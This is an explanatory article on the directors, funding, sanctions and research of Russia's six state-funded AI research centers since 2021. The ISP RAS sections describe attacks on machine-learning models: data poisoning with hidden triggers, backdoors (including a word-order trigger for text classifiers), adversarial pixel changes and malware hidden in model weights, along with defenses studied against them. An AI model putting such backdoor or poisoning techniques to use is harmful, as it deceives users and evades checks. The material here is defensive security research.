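# Directors of Russia's state-funded AI research centers since 2021

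## The six centers, their funding and their directors

In October 2021 the Russian government chose six institutions to host AI research centers and offered each a grant of up to 1 billion rubles, then a little over $14 million. The money came from the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which carries out Russia's national AI strategy. Five of the hosts are universities: the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the Higher School of Economics (HSE), all in or near Moscow; ITMO University in St. Petersburg; and Innopolis University in Tatarstan. The sixth, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS), belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences. Its center is the only one with a mandate for "trusted AI", the official Russian term for AI that meets security standards and does not harm people, society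 or the state.

Each center is a unit inside its host institution, with its own staff and often its own head. This matters most at ISP RAS, where the institute's director is a public figure but the center's head is hard to identify.

### The 2021 competition and its money

The competition opened on July 15, 2021. The Ministry of Economic Development supervised it, and the Analytical Center for the Government ran it. Applicants could bid in 14 areas, according to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021). Most were branches of the economy, such as medicine, farming and city infrastructure, but the list also included cybersecurity, the ethics of AI, and tools for analyzing and verifying AI systems. Vladislav Fedulov, the deputy minister, said the jury would particularly favor applications that businesses, public authorities and individuals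 could use in the short term. Groups that wanted to work on safety therefore had good reason to propose tools that were ready to use.

Thirty-six organizations applied. According to HSE University, the Analytical Center formed an expert council to review the bids, and a working group chaired by Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko, which included 16 experts, voted on the winners. ITMO.NEWS, ITMO University's news service, mentions a shortlist of nine before the vote. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a newsletter from an American research organization, dates the decision to October 4 and found no unexpected names among the six winners.

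Two totals circulate for the money, and they measure different things. The 5.4 billion rubles in the July announcement was what the government meant to spend. The 7 billion that Chernyshenko gave in October also counts "extra-budgetary financing", that is, money from outside the state budget, such as the share Sber, Russia's largest bank, agreed to pay at Skoltech. If the state spent exactly what it had announced, the six centers received 900 million rubles each on average and outside money came to 1.6 billion, or 23% of the total. Had every center received the full 1 billion, the state's part would have been 6 billion and the outside part 1 billion, or 14%. Either way the state paid for most of it. (For the third round of grants, in June 2025, the partners' minimum was 30%.)

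The National AI portal's *Research* gives a third figure, 1 billion rubles in grants "received by all research centers". This is consistent with the other two only if it is the amount per center or an early running total. The National AI portal's *National strategy* puts the federal project at 24.1 billion rubles of budget money and 5.1 billion from other sources, so the centers' announced 5.4 billion was just over a fifth of the budget money.

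### The directors

The official names in this table follow the national portal. "Not established" means that no good source settles the point.

| Host | Official name of the center | Mandate | Directors, 2021 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skoltech | AI Research Center | AI for management decisions on cutting carbon footprints | Evgeny Burnaev, since October 2021 |
| ITMO | Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry | AI for the creative work of engineers, designers and managers | Alexander Boukhanovsky; formal start date not established, still head after the June 2025 grants |
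| MIPT | Research Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems | AI for business and industrial tasks | Vyacheslav Kondratyev, in post in 2023 or later; start date, end date and any successor not established |
| HSE | Research Center for Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Technologies | AI technologies that serve several sectors, and AI for "other priority sectors" | Alexey Masyutin, then Alexey Naumov; date of the change not established |
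| Innopolis University | Research Center of Artificial Intelligence for Digital Transformation of Economy | AI for the digital transformation of the economy | Ramil Kuleev, as head of the university's AI Institute, 2021–2024; successor not established |
| ISP RAS | Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence | Trusted AI | Not established (Arutyun Avetisyan directs the host institute) |

Skoltech (2021) named Burnaev, then an associate professor, when it announced the grant. He works on applied machine learning and has since become vice president for AI development. He also leads the "Learnable Intelligence" group at AIRI, a Moscow AI institute, according to *Evgeny Burnaev*, a profile from the Skolkovo technology conference Startup Village.

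Boukhanovsky spoke for ITMO's AI center from its first day, although the university then introduced him as head of its National Center for Cognitive Research. After the 2025 grants, ITMO.NEWS described him as head of both the AI center and the School of Translational Information Technologies.

The evidence for MIPT comes mainly from a panel at KazanForum, an economic forum in Tatarstan. Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Kondratyev* identifies him as head of the MIPT center, one of six such heads in the country. The article is undated, but the organizers put a question to ChatGPT during the session, so the session took place in 2023 or later. Kondratyev was also first author of the center's own account of its results, *Prospects for Using Artificial Intelligence in Applied Business Tasks* (Kondratyev, Pivovarov and colleagues, 2022). At the forum he complained that engineers, trained in traditional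 mathematical modeling, do not trust the new technology, and he called for retraining all of the country's engineers.

The same article calls Kuleev director of Innopolis University's Artificial Intelligence Institute. *Dr. Ramil Kuleev*, a biography from TUF, a university in Pakistan, says he set up and led that institute from 2021 to 2024, with more than 100 experts and over $20 million in revenue. It also still calls him director, so the end date may be wrong. Innopolis University's *Center for Artificial Intelligence* names him as head of a center that dates from 2014. None of these titles is the official name of the federally funded center. He is identified here as its director because the university probably ran its grant through the institute he led. His research is in medical image analysis, drug discovery and materials design. In 2023 he founded Inventum AI, an Abu Dhabi company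 that makes software for the last two.

Masyutin directed the HSE center before Naumov, but the dates of their terms are unclear. An earlier version of HSE University's *Team* lists Masyutin as director and Naumov as head of the center's "Fundamental research" area, while the later version lists Naumov as director. Masyutin's published work for the center is applied. He was first author of *On the Development of Applied AI Solutions for Technological Security* (Masyutin, Savchenko and colleagues, 2022). Naumov is a mathematician who came to HSE in 2016 with doctorates from Moscow State University and Bielefeld (HSE University, *Alexey Naumov*). His earlier grants funded work on random matrices and other high-dimensional random objects.

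The remaining center is at ISP RAS, whose director, Avetisyan, is a full member of the Academy of Sciences and a deputy to the Academy's president. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, a database of Russian mathematics, is *Avetisyan, Arutyun Ishkhanovich*. It lists publications from 2001, when he wrote on parallel programming, to 2022, when he wrote on trusted AI. The center has a separate entry, *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS*, which lists 162 people but no head.

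Denis Turdakov is the obvious candidate for head of the center. He was first and corresponding author of *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2022), which presented the center's field. Math-Net.Ru's *Turdakov Denis Yur'evich* lists the center first among his four affiliations, ahead of HSE, Moscow State University and ISP RAS itself. However, none of these sources gives him the title, and the same evidence would fit a senior researcher who wrote the paper but does not head the center.

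### What a director controls

Directors share control of their centers with at least three outside parties. The ministry approved the competition's guideline, which defines a center's end product as software, or hardware with software, at a high level of technological maturity. As grant operator, the Analytical Center ran the selection. Applicants also needed an industrial partner, which, according to Skoltech, decides what the center should focus on and funds that part of the research.

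The main partner of ITMO's center was Gazprom Neft, an oil company, and the center's first project was a system to help plan the development of oil and gas fields. Boukhanovsky expected the results to apply to other industries. He said the center planned to release its projects for free use under open licenses, in line with the grant's conditions and its agreement with the partners.

HSE is one example of how a host divides the remaining authority. Under Masyutin, an Advisory Committee chaired by the rector, Nikita Anisimov, set the center's strategy and checked whether it met its tasks. A Coordination Council under a vice president, Igor Agamirzian, managed the project teams and set the stages of the work. Its members included managers from Sber, Yandex and MTS AI. A Project Office dealt with the grantor. HSE University lists Masyutin as a member of both the committee and the council, but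 not as chair of either. This suggests that the director was closer to an executive who answers to a board than to a professor with a laboratory, and that the center's research agenda should not be read as a record of his personal priorities. It is not established whether the other five hosts have the same arrangement.

State oversight of the centers changed after the first grants ran out. In December 2024, www1.ru's *Curator of AI Development Appointed in Russia* (2024) reported that a new division of the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation fund, would coordinate the existing centers and organize the selection of new ones, again under the ministry. By the June 2025 awards, Skoltech (2025) named the Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments as the supervising body.

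### Sanctions on the hosts

Three of the six hosts are under United States sanctions. On August 2, 2022, the State Department sanctioned MIPT for operating in Russia's defense sector and Skoltech for operating in its technology sector. The sanctions freeze any property they have under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. The US Department of State's *Notice of 2022 Department of State Sanctions Actions* (2025) lists both, along with the Skolkovo Foundation, which was already under sanctions by 2025, when it was to begin coordinating the centers. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* shows that Skoltech was still on the Treasury's list in September 2026.

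Skoltech's president responded to the designation the next day in his *President's address* (2022). He denied that the institute did secret research for the military and called the decision an attempt to exhaust Russia's intellectual potential. He also wrote that the same thing had happened to MIPT eight months before. The State Department's notice gives both institutions the same date, so he may have meant an earlier measure.

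US sanctions on ISP RAS followed on October 30, 2024. Lursoft, a Latvian business-data company, reproduces the US listing, and Ukraine's military intelligence service (GUR) includes the institute among sanctioned organizations in *Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences*. Comparable sanctions on ITMO, HSE and Innopolis University have not been confirmed.

### "Strong AI" and "trusted AI"

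Two of the centers have names that sound like terms from the international debate about AI risk, so it is worth checking what a speaker means before interpreting either name that way.

Avetisyan uses "strong AI" to mean AI that reasons and plans at a human level, which is close to what English-speaking researchers call artificial general intelligence. ITMO has used less demanding definitions. In 2021 it described strong AI as AI that can match the creative work of a professional such as a designer, an engineer or a manager, and its first vice rector, Daria Kozlova, spoke of AI "that can manage complex creative tasks". A program that lays out an oil field well could qualify. By 2025 Boukhanovsky was using the phrase for technologies that would help to mass-produce specialized AI systems, which is even further from a machine with general human abilities. So a center for "Strong Artificial Intelligence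 in Industry" is a center for industrial design and planning software, and its name is not evidence that ITMO set out to build human-level AI or to guard against it. DataGuidance's *Russia* noted that President Putin's Decree 124 of February 15, 2024, which revised the national AI strategy, added the term to the strategy's definitions.

The revised strategy also defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards, are developed with regard for objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and whose use cannot harm a person, violate a person's basic rights and freedoms, or damage the interests of society and the state. Avetisyan (2025) reproduced the full definition on his slides for a talk that February. He commented that cybersecurity is only part of what makes AI trusted.

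An inspector can test a system against a security standard, if there is one, but nobody can show that using a neural network excludes every possibility of harm. Taken literally, the definition therefore fits no AI system now in use. It also puts the interests of the state beside the rights of the individual, with no rule for cases where they conflict. In practice, then, much depends on the standards. Avetisyan's institute had been running its center under the trusted AI name for more than two years when a journal of the Academy accepted his article *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Avetisyan, 2024), three weeks after the decree. In it he wrote that attempts to set standards for developing trusted AI had so far not succeeded.

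## ISP RAS: tools for trusted AI, 2021–2024

Since 2002, ISP RAS has been developing tools that search program code for mistakes. Avetisyan argued that a center devoted to AI was needed because such tools are not enough, and he presented this argument to the presidium of the Academy of Sciences on November 23, 2021, three weeks after the center's grant agreement. The presidium agreed that AI adds new types of errors and vulnerabilities to the classic ones in software. It also wrote that uncontrolled development could become a threat to humanity, and it asked one of the Academy's councils to work out a method for assessing trust in AI by June 2022.

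### Why checking the code is not enough

An ordinary program's code shows what it will do, but a neural network's behavior comes mostly from its parameters, the numbers that training fits to data. The network can give wrong answers even if all the code around it is correct. In the 2022 article that grew out of his report, Avetisyan called machine learning models the weak point of AI systems and described how they are attacked. Attackers can add a small marker to a few training pictures so that the same marker later triggers a wrong answer. Sometimes changing a single pixel is enough to make a model classify a duck as a horse. Attackers can also hide several megabytes of malicious code in a model's parameters, where antivirus software does not find it.

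Avetisyan put the argument most plainly in a January 2025 talk reviewing the center's first years. He wrote on his slides that the main information in an AI system is in its data, so the traditional tools for secure software are of little use for AI. He had been more moderate in 2022, when he still wanted static analysis of the code underneath the models because flaws there give attackers another way in. He also admitted then that nobody knew whether the published defenses would work on real systems, and that the kind of attacker researchers study most is rarely effective in practice.

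The Russian researchers Gavrilenko and Gavrilenko concluded in *Exploiting artificial neural networks machine learning errors for attacks on AI systems* (2021) that trusted AI cannot be created within the current neural-network paradigm. Avetisyan's program was based on the opposite assumption, that good enough tools could bring neural-network systems up to a chosen level of trust. The program dealt with the AI of its time, and Avetisyan wrote in 2022 that nobody knew when strong AI would be developed, or even how.

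In the autumn of 2022, Turdakov and colleagues described the center's plans to produce trusted versions of the main machine learning frameworks and tools to defend against attacks specific to AI. The center would also work on ways of explaining models, build benchmarks for measuring trust, and combine the tools in a cloud platform. To show that the threat was real, its staff had successfully attacked a system that segments X-ray images and models that estimate a person's age from gene activity. Turdakov and colleagues also pointed out that a model immune to adversarial attacks is trivial to build if it has no minimum accuracy to meet, since a program that answers "cat" to every picture can never be tricked into changing its answer. By their count, the center had 16 papers in leading conferences and journals. Avetisyan put the total at more than 70 by 2024.

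### Trusted versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow

PyTorch and TensorFlow are open-source code libraries that developers use to build and run neural networks. According to Avetisyan, PyTorch has 7 million lines of code and TensorFlow has 10 million. The center checked both with two standard techniques.

Static analysis searches source code, without running it, for constructions that can cause errors. One example on Avetisyan's slides is a function that reserves six bytes of memory for a word. "Hello" and its end marker fit, but "Privet", the Russian equivalent, is one byte too long, and the extra byte overwrites the address the program should return to. An attacker who controls that byte may be able to redirect the program. Fuzzing runs the program repeatedly on altered inputs and records those that make it crash or hang.

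The center used Svace, the institute's own analyzer, for static analysis and Sydr for fuzzing. Sydr also works out what input would make the program follow a path it has not yet taken. The team chose the model-loading component as a promising target because developers often take trained models from sources they cannot vouch for.

| Technique | Errors found in PyTorch | Errors found in TensorFlow |
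|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (Sydr) | 7 | 1 |
| Static analysis (Svace) | 13 | 8 |

Turdakov and colleagues reported the errors to the frameworks' developers and proposed fixes for some of them. They collected all the fixes in "trusted" versions of PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2, which the center's industrial partners were trying out in 2022. The center later named these versions TrustTorch and TrustFlow. By January 2025, according to Avetisyan, PyTorch and TensorFlow had accepted more than 80 of the center's patches.

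The accepted patches are good evidence that the center's work was useful, because the frameworks' maintainers had to approve them and every user of the frameworks benefits. Readers can infer little from the number of patches about how serious the errors were or how many remain in the 17 million lines of code. Both frameworks change dozens of times a day, so a trusted copy soon falls behind unless someone keeps checking the new code. The center built an automated system to do this.

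None of this shows how a trained model will behave. A model poisoned to misread stop signs with a certain sticker on them will still misread them on a patched framework, even though all its arithmetic is correct. A patch can prevent other problems, such as a specially prepared model file crashing the computer that loads it. Turdakov and colleagues called the trusted frameworks the center's main applied result of 2022. By Avetisyan's own argument, that result addressed the part of the problem that the institute already knew how to handle.

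### CC-Cert: a guarantee against random changes

The center's work on models themselves included a method for certifying that a classifier will keep its answer when its input changes. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues developed the method mostly at Skoltech, described it in *CC-Cert* (2021), and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2022. They acknowledged partial support from the ISP RAS center's grant, but their first version dates from September 2021, before the grant agreement, so the grant probably helped them finish the work rather than start it.

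The method starts from a picture and a classifier that gives each possible class a probability. Call this list of probabilities p. Now change the picture at random, for example by rotating it through a random angle, and call the new list p_T. Two quantities matter:

- Z is the largest change in the probability of any single class between p and p_T.
- d is half the gap between the two highest probabilities in p.

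If Z is smaller than d, the answer cannot change, because the leading class loses less than d and every other class gains less than d, while the gap between them was at least 2d. The probability that a random change alters the answer is therefore at most P(Z ≥ d), which the method bounds.

Take any positive number t. Z is at least d exactly when exp(tZ) is at least exp(td). Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative, with mean m, can reach a level a in at most a fraction m/a of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above m. Applied to exp(tZ) and the level exp(td), it gives

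P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

Here E is the mean over all the random changes. The bound holds for every positive t, so one can try many values and keep the lowest result.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A classifier gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.25, so d = 0.2. With t = 20, suppose the mean of exp(20Z) is 1.5. Since exp(4) is about 54.6, the bound is 1.5/54.6, or about 0.027, so at most about 2.7% of the random changes can alter the answer. With t = 10 and a mean of 1.22, the bound would be 0.17, which is still valid but much less useful.

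In practice nobody knows the true mean, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it. They apply 200 random changes, compute the bound for 500 values of t and keep the lowest bound. They repeat this 30 times, take the highest result and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. If the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about equal to its mean, the chance that the final figure is too low is less than one in a billion.

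The bound depends on the assumption about the standard deviation. If one rotation in 10,000 fools the classifier, there is about a 55% chance that all 6,000 sampled changes miss it, and the computed bound could then be far below one in 10,000. Such a rare, large jump violates the assumption, but the samples would not reveal it.

They tested the method on 500 pictures per experiment. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, an ordinary network classified 91.2% of pictures correctly. It classified 73.4% correctly at every rotation they tried within 10 degrees either way, and the method certified nearly as many, 71.0%, with a failure probability below one in 10,000. The gap was wider for changes of contrast (91.6% correct, 69.6% certified). When contrast and brightness changed together, the method certified nothing because the network failed on every picture.

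The guarantee covers changes drawn at random from a known distribution, but an attacker looks for a change that works. In the example above, the 2.7% may contain many such changes, and he needs only one. Pautov and colleagues wrote that they had not considered the worst case, and one of their results shows why it matters. When both size and brightness varied, the method certified 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures at its strictest level, a failure probability below one in ten billion, but only 10.2% passed at every setting on a fixed grid. If both figures refer to the same 500 pictures, at least one picture certified at this level failed at a setting the team had tried.

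*PROVEN* (2018) had already taken this approach, giving up 0.01% of confidence to certify larger changes than worst-case methods could. *CC-Cert* extended the idea from small added noise to rotation, blur and similar changes. Ivan Oseledets was an author of both papers.

The method is better suited to accidents than to attacks, because a tilted camera or bad light is much closer to a random draw than an attacker's choice is. The center nevertheless included it in its tool for defending models against adversarial attacks. In December 2023, Avetisyan described defense against such attacks as a hard research problem. He cited a public leaderboard on which the best accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large image collection, had been 59.56% that April. Even a strong result of this kind would not prove that a system is secure. *On the robustness and security of Artificial Intelligence systems*,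 another Russian paper, points out that small changes matter because people do not notice them. Where machines exchange data only with each other, an attacker can make changes of any size.

### Detecting a language model's errors

Reliability also includes signaling when an answer may be wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin et al., 2022) compared methods for doing this with language models. The center's grant supported the work, although only one of the twelve authors, Artem Shelmanov, listed the center as an affiliation.

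They used four datasets and two models that were modern at the time, ELECTRA (110 million parameters) and DeBERTa (138 million). Three of the tasks were to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a sentence is acceptable English, and whether a review is positive. The fourth was to find names in a text. They ran each experiment six times with different random seeds.

The simplest way to spot an unreliable answer is to check whether the model's top probability is low, but neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation, runs the model several times with different parts switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. The team also proposed measuring how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from the nearest class in the training data, which takes little computation.

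On the sentence-pair task, ELECTRA was right 88.4% of the time. If people labeled the 20% of cases that Monte Carlo dropout marked as most uncertain, the combined accuracy rose to 96.0%, compared with 94.7% when cases were chosen by the model's top probability and about 90.7% when they were chosen at random. The simple top-probability signal therefore provided most of the gain over random selection, and Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation, added 1.3 percentage points. The team's less computationally demanding method reached 95.2%. With 40% of cases handed over, it reached 98.5%, slightly ahead of a group of separately trained models at 98.2%. The combined figures assume that the human never makes a mistake.

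The low-compute methods did clearly worse at finding names than a group of models or Monte Carlo dropout. Turdakov and colleagues overstated how well these methods worked in their account of the center's work. They wrote that the low-compute methods substantially improved error detection over more compute-intensive ones, and they cited both kinds of task.

These results are for small classifiers from 2022 and cannot be carried over to the much larger models now in use. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) continued the research in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, turning to models that write text, such as translation systems, and to inputs that a model is not fit to handle. *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (2024) applied the test design to models that classify variable stars.

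### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because it gives wrong answers only when the attacker's signal, or trigger, is present. Backdoors illustrate Avetisyan's argument about data, since there may be no faulty code to find.

The defenses on his slides came largely from researchers outside Russia. One removes neurons that seldom activate, on the theory that they probably encode the trigger. Another uses explanation methods to find the part of a picture that drives the model's answer, cuts it out and fills the gap with a generative model. The center's tool counters malicious code hidden in a model's parameters by training a new model to imitate the suspect one, or by rounding the parameters to corrupt the code. It can also run the model in isolation and monitor its behavior.

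The center's own finished result in this area was a new backdoor attack on text classifiers that uses word order as the trigger, which its researchers presented in 2023. In December 2023 and again in January 2025, Avetisyan described the center's defenses against invisible poisoning of images as work in progress. He gave no detection rates for the backdoor tools in either talk, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

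### Heart traces and SLAVA

By 2024 Avetisyan was applying the idea of trusted AI more widely. In March he reported to the presidium on the problems that AI causes in medicine and the humanities. Two joint projects from this period also used the term broadly.

The first was an experiment with Yandex, a Russian technology company, and Sechenov University, a medical school in Moscow. Because hospitals often cannot share patients' records, the partners used federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting updates, which are combined into a common model. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, from 12-lead electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Avetisyan called it the first such experiment in Russia and reported high sensitivity (few missed cases) and high specificity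 (few false alarms), but gave no figures. The experiment addressed privacy more than reliability, and federated learning does not fully protect privacy. The institute's laboratory in this field studies, among other things, attacks on the privacy of federated training.

The second project was SLAVA ("Sociopolitical Landscape and Value Analysis"), a test for large language models that the institute developed with the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA). It has about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, political science, geography and national security, taken from the official question banks for state exams and school tests. Avetisyan presented it under the heading "censoring large models" and said the models had answered a low share of the questions correctly. The paper *SLAVA* (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues, 2025) had eight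 authors from RANEPA and one from ISP RAS.

Whether a high SLAVA score indicates reliability depends on the question. For a question about the year of a battle, the official answer is the correct one, so agreement with it measures accuracy. A reliable model should also be right when someone rewords the question or adds irrelevant text, and should show doubt when it does not know. Two of SLAVA's authors seem to accept this distinction. In slides for RANEPA's AI research center, they used SLAVA to check factual knowledge of the humanities and defined reliability separately, as continuing to work under varied conditions.

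On disputed questions, agreement with an official answer may measure only adherence to the official position. A model could repeat that position however the question is worded and still be wrong. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, one framed as pro-Russian and the other as pro-Ukrainian, and used these labels to describe the direction of an argument, not its truth. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) counted a propagandistic tone, or evasion of sensitive historical events, as a fault. A model that gave the official Russian view of a sovereignty dispute as settled fact could gain a point on a test like SLAVA and lose one under these criteria. How much this affects SLAVA's scores depends on how many of its 14,000 questions are disputed.

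Newer Russian tests can avoid the problem by using different questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) introduced two tests for public release, one of which consists mainly of short factual questions with unambiguous answers.

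## Skoltech, ITMO, HSE, MIPT and Innopolis: programs and reliability work, 2021–2024

The other five centers had no mandate for trusted AI. Their directors had promised software to industrial partners and mostly treated reliability as a feature of those products. The fullest accounts are in a series of reports by the centers, published in the autumn of 2022 in *Doklady*, a journal of the Academy of Sciences. The journal received the reports from these five centers on October 28 and had accepted them all by November 3. This left reviewers little time, so the performance figures below are best read as the centers' own claims.

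### Skoltech: climate risk and oil fields

In October 2021 Burnaev committed to building AI that would help managers cut carbon footprints. Skoltech announced tools for monitoring greenhouse gases by satellite, a platform for managing companies' environmental and social risks, and a "self-learning" model of underground reservoirs. The partners were Sber, Gazprom Neft and CityAir, an air-quality monitoring company.

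The center was funded to cut carbon footprints, and at the launch its reservoir model was meant for planning the injection of carbon dioxide underground for storage. A year later, Burnaev, Bernshtein and colleagues (2022) presented the model in *Fundamental research and developments in the field of applied artificial intelligence* as a way for Gazprom Neft to recover more oil and gas and drill fewer badly placed wells. They still listed less environmental damage among the aims of their work for the company, but they did not mention carbon storage.

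This project also had the most to do with reliability. Nobody can see an oil reservoir directly, so engineers infer its shape from wells, pressure tests and seismic surveys. They feed the output of one model into the next, and errors travel with it. Burnaev's team wanted to carry the uncertainty of the measurements through the whole chain, so that the final forecast would come with a confidence interval:

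1. The software combines measurements of unequal quality into one map of how easily fluid flows through the rock. It estimates each point from the measurements around it and adjusts their weights to improve its predictions.
2. Generative networks produce possible maps of the field that fit both the data and what geologists know about how the rock formed.
3. A simulator calculates how much oil each version of the field would have produced, and the software corrects the versions that do not match the real production history. Because full simulators are slow, a fast approximation does most of the early work.
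4. The versions that match the history give a range of forecasts.

In a hypothetical example, the matching versions predict between 6 and 14 million tons. A company that sees only the 10-million-ton average may build a pipeline larger than it needs.

The team tested the first step by hiding one measurement at a time and predicting it from the rest. According to Burnaev and colleagues, their method did much better than kriging, the usual method in geology. The third step was still in development in 2022, so the team had not yet produced the confidence intervals it was aiming for. Such intervals cover only the uncertainties that modelers include in the calculation. The team acknowledged that some sources of error are harder to handle, such as wrong formulas in the simulator or an unrealistic picture of the geology.

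For Gazprom Neft, the center also trained a network to forecast Arctic sea ice up to ten days ahead, and it clearly beat simple baselines. Training on several seas at once improved its forecasts for regions outside its training data, which is a modest form of reliability on unusual inputs. For Sber, the center calculated the probability of floods, droughts, hail and strong winds on a grid of 27-kilometer squares and added climate risk to a model of borrowers' credit risk. It also found ways to train large neural networks with less memory. These methods reduced memory use, energy use and emissions by 15% when applied to the image generator ruDALLE.

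### ITMO: planning an oil field with "strong AI"

In *Intelligent technologies for digital transformation of industrial production*, Boukhanovsky (2022) defined strong AI as the algorithmic reproduction of people's higher cognitive functions in creative tasks, which require people to extract meaning and work with it. He classed speech recognition and machine vision as "weak" AI because they reproduce only basic functions.

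The center's largest example was the planning system for Gazprom Neft. Before building an oil field, a company must decide in what order crews will drill wells, lay pipelines and put up power lines, often before it knows what crews and equipment it will have. The system works roughly as follows:

1. It analyzes documents from finished projects and stores what it finds in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts.
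2. From the graph, it builds quick approximate models of how productive crews are at each operation.
3. It generates many candidate schedules and scores them with these models. An evolutionary algorithm drops the poor schedules, then combines and alters the good ones to make new candidates, and repeats the process.
4. It returns a schedule that can cover up to 60,000 linked operations and 500 crews.

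The second step is the weak point. If a new field differs from the earlier ones, the estimates will be inaccurate, and the algorithm will tend to select schedules that look fast only because their estimates are too optimistic. Boukhanovsky wanted plans that would still work when resources changed, but he did not report how finished projects compared with their plans.

He did report large savings:

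| Tool | Claimed gain |
|---|---|
| Field-planning system | Plans up to 30% more effective, 16–20 times less labor |
| Design of industrial sites in the Far North | Project documents up to 10 times faster |
| Planning of oil and gas production | Plans 20–25% better, prepared 5 times faster |
| FEDOT.Industrial, which builds machine learning models automatically | Development 10–18 times faster |
| GEFEST, which designs physical structures | Design 15–25 times faster than a qualified specialist |

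FEDOT.Industrial was compared on quality as well as speed. In 75% of cases, its results were at least as good as those the best specialists produced by hand.

Faster development makes checking more important, particularly as Boukhanovsky wanted people without advanced skills to be able to build AI systems. The center therefore made a "digital test ground" for measuring a system's accuracy, stability and operating limits. The tests follow GOST R 59898-2021, a Russian standard for the quality of AI systems. This standard is narrower than the standards for developing trusted AI that Avetisyan found lacking, but developers could already use it to assess a finished system.

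The test ground can examine a model without access to its inner workings. It automatically trains a second model and uses that model's output in place of the correct answer. To measure stability, it draws many new samples from the test data and generates artificial cases. A model whose accuracy averages 92% but ranges from 84% to 97% across the samples (again, invented numbers) is less trustworthy than one that stays between 90% and 93%.

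Boukhanovsky wrote that the center had tried the test ground on medical image models and on software that predicts equipment failures, and that the test ground increased test coverage 3 to 10 times. Higher coverage means more situations are tested, which is useful but doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. A stand-in model trained on similar data may also give the same wrong answers as the model under test.

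ITMO also set up export controls for its AI research materials. Boukhanovsky presented them as a way to make open publication lawful rather than to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

At the launch, ITMO News named the Russian branches of Siemens and Huawei as future partners. In 2022 Boukhanovsky named the oil companies Gazprom Neft and Rosneft as the main users of the center's results. By June 2025 the center had attracted 22 industrial partners, according to ITMO News, and its products included a tool for detecting anomalies in magnetic scans of pipelines.

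### HSE: what "technological security" means

The title of the HSE center's 2022 report refers to AI for "technological security". Masyutin and colleagues never defined the phrase, but they paired it with "technological sovereignty". Their examples make it fairly clear that they meant Russia's ability to manage without foreign technology, not the safety of AI. They justified the center's recommendation systems by Russia's restricted access to technology markets, its courses by the need to replace foreign ones, and its drug development software by the difficulty of importing medicines.

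Some of the center's more than 25 projects used AI for security in the ordinary sense. For Sberbank, the center worked on detecting suspicious transactions. A computer vision library that Masyutin presented in 2023 could find weapons in images, and the center had also tested it on finding missing people. Other projects were purely commercial. In HSE University's *From the Laboratory to the Market*, Masyutin described a platform that forecasts demand for hotel rooms from more than 480 factors. It was running in six hotels, with an accuracy of "up to 94%". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the typical accuracy or how the center measured it.

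The center's closest work to reliability was more theoretical. HSE University's *About the Centre* lists uncertainty estimation as one of four basic research topics. Masyutin and colleagues also described a result on the errors of learning algorithms that Naumov, the center's later director, had helped to prove. The problem is to solve an equation Ax = b when nobody can observe A and b themselves, only noisy samples of them. The algorithm starts with a guess x and corrects it after each sample:

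new x = x − α(Aₙx − bₙ)

Here Aₙ and bₙ are the latest samples, and α is a fixed step size. Suppose A is 2, b is 6 and the step size is 0.1, so the right answer is 3. Even if the guess is already 3, a sample with Aₙ = 2.5 and bₙ = 5 will move it to 3 − 0.1 × (7.5 − 5) = 2.75. With a fixed step size the guess never fully settles, so a user needs to know how far it is likely to stray. Naumov and his co-authors proved bounds on this error that hold with high probability, under weaker conditions on the samples than earlier work required.

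Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, uses algorithms of this kind to estimate how good a strategy is. The bounds help determine when such an estimate is accurate, but not whether the rewards describe what people want or how the program will act in a new situation. The paper dates from June 2021, before the grant competition opened, so the center deserves little credit for it.

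Another team trained a small network to estimate students' emotions and engagement from video of their faces. It can run on the student's own device, which gives some privacy because the video isn't sent to a server. A teacher could still act on a wrong reading of a child's face.

Masyutin was still head of the center when he presented its 2021–2024 results at the 2024 AI Journey conference. According to HSE University's *HSE'S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ*, he stressed that the center had begun with partners in finance, telecommunications and IT and had since added companies in tourism, transportation safety and manufacturing.

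### Innopolis: decision support

The Innopolis center planned a common set of algorithms for many industries. *Intersectoral artificial intelligence technologies* (Kornaev, Nikonov and Kuleev, 2022) describes work on medical decisions, enterprise security and the search for new materials. A service for detecting lung disease was already running. The center had built the first part of a system with the oil company Tatneft to spot oil spills and unauthorized work near pipelines and other infrastructure. It was also developing a platform with the chemical company Sibur and others that it hoped would cut the number of laboratory experiments by 30–40%.

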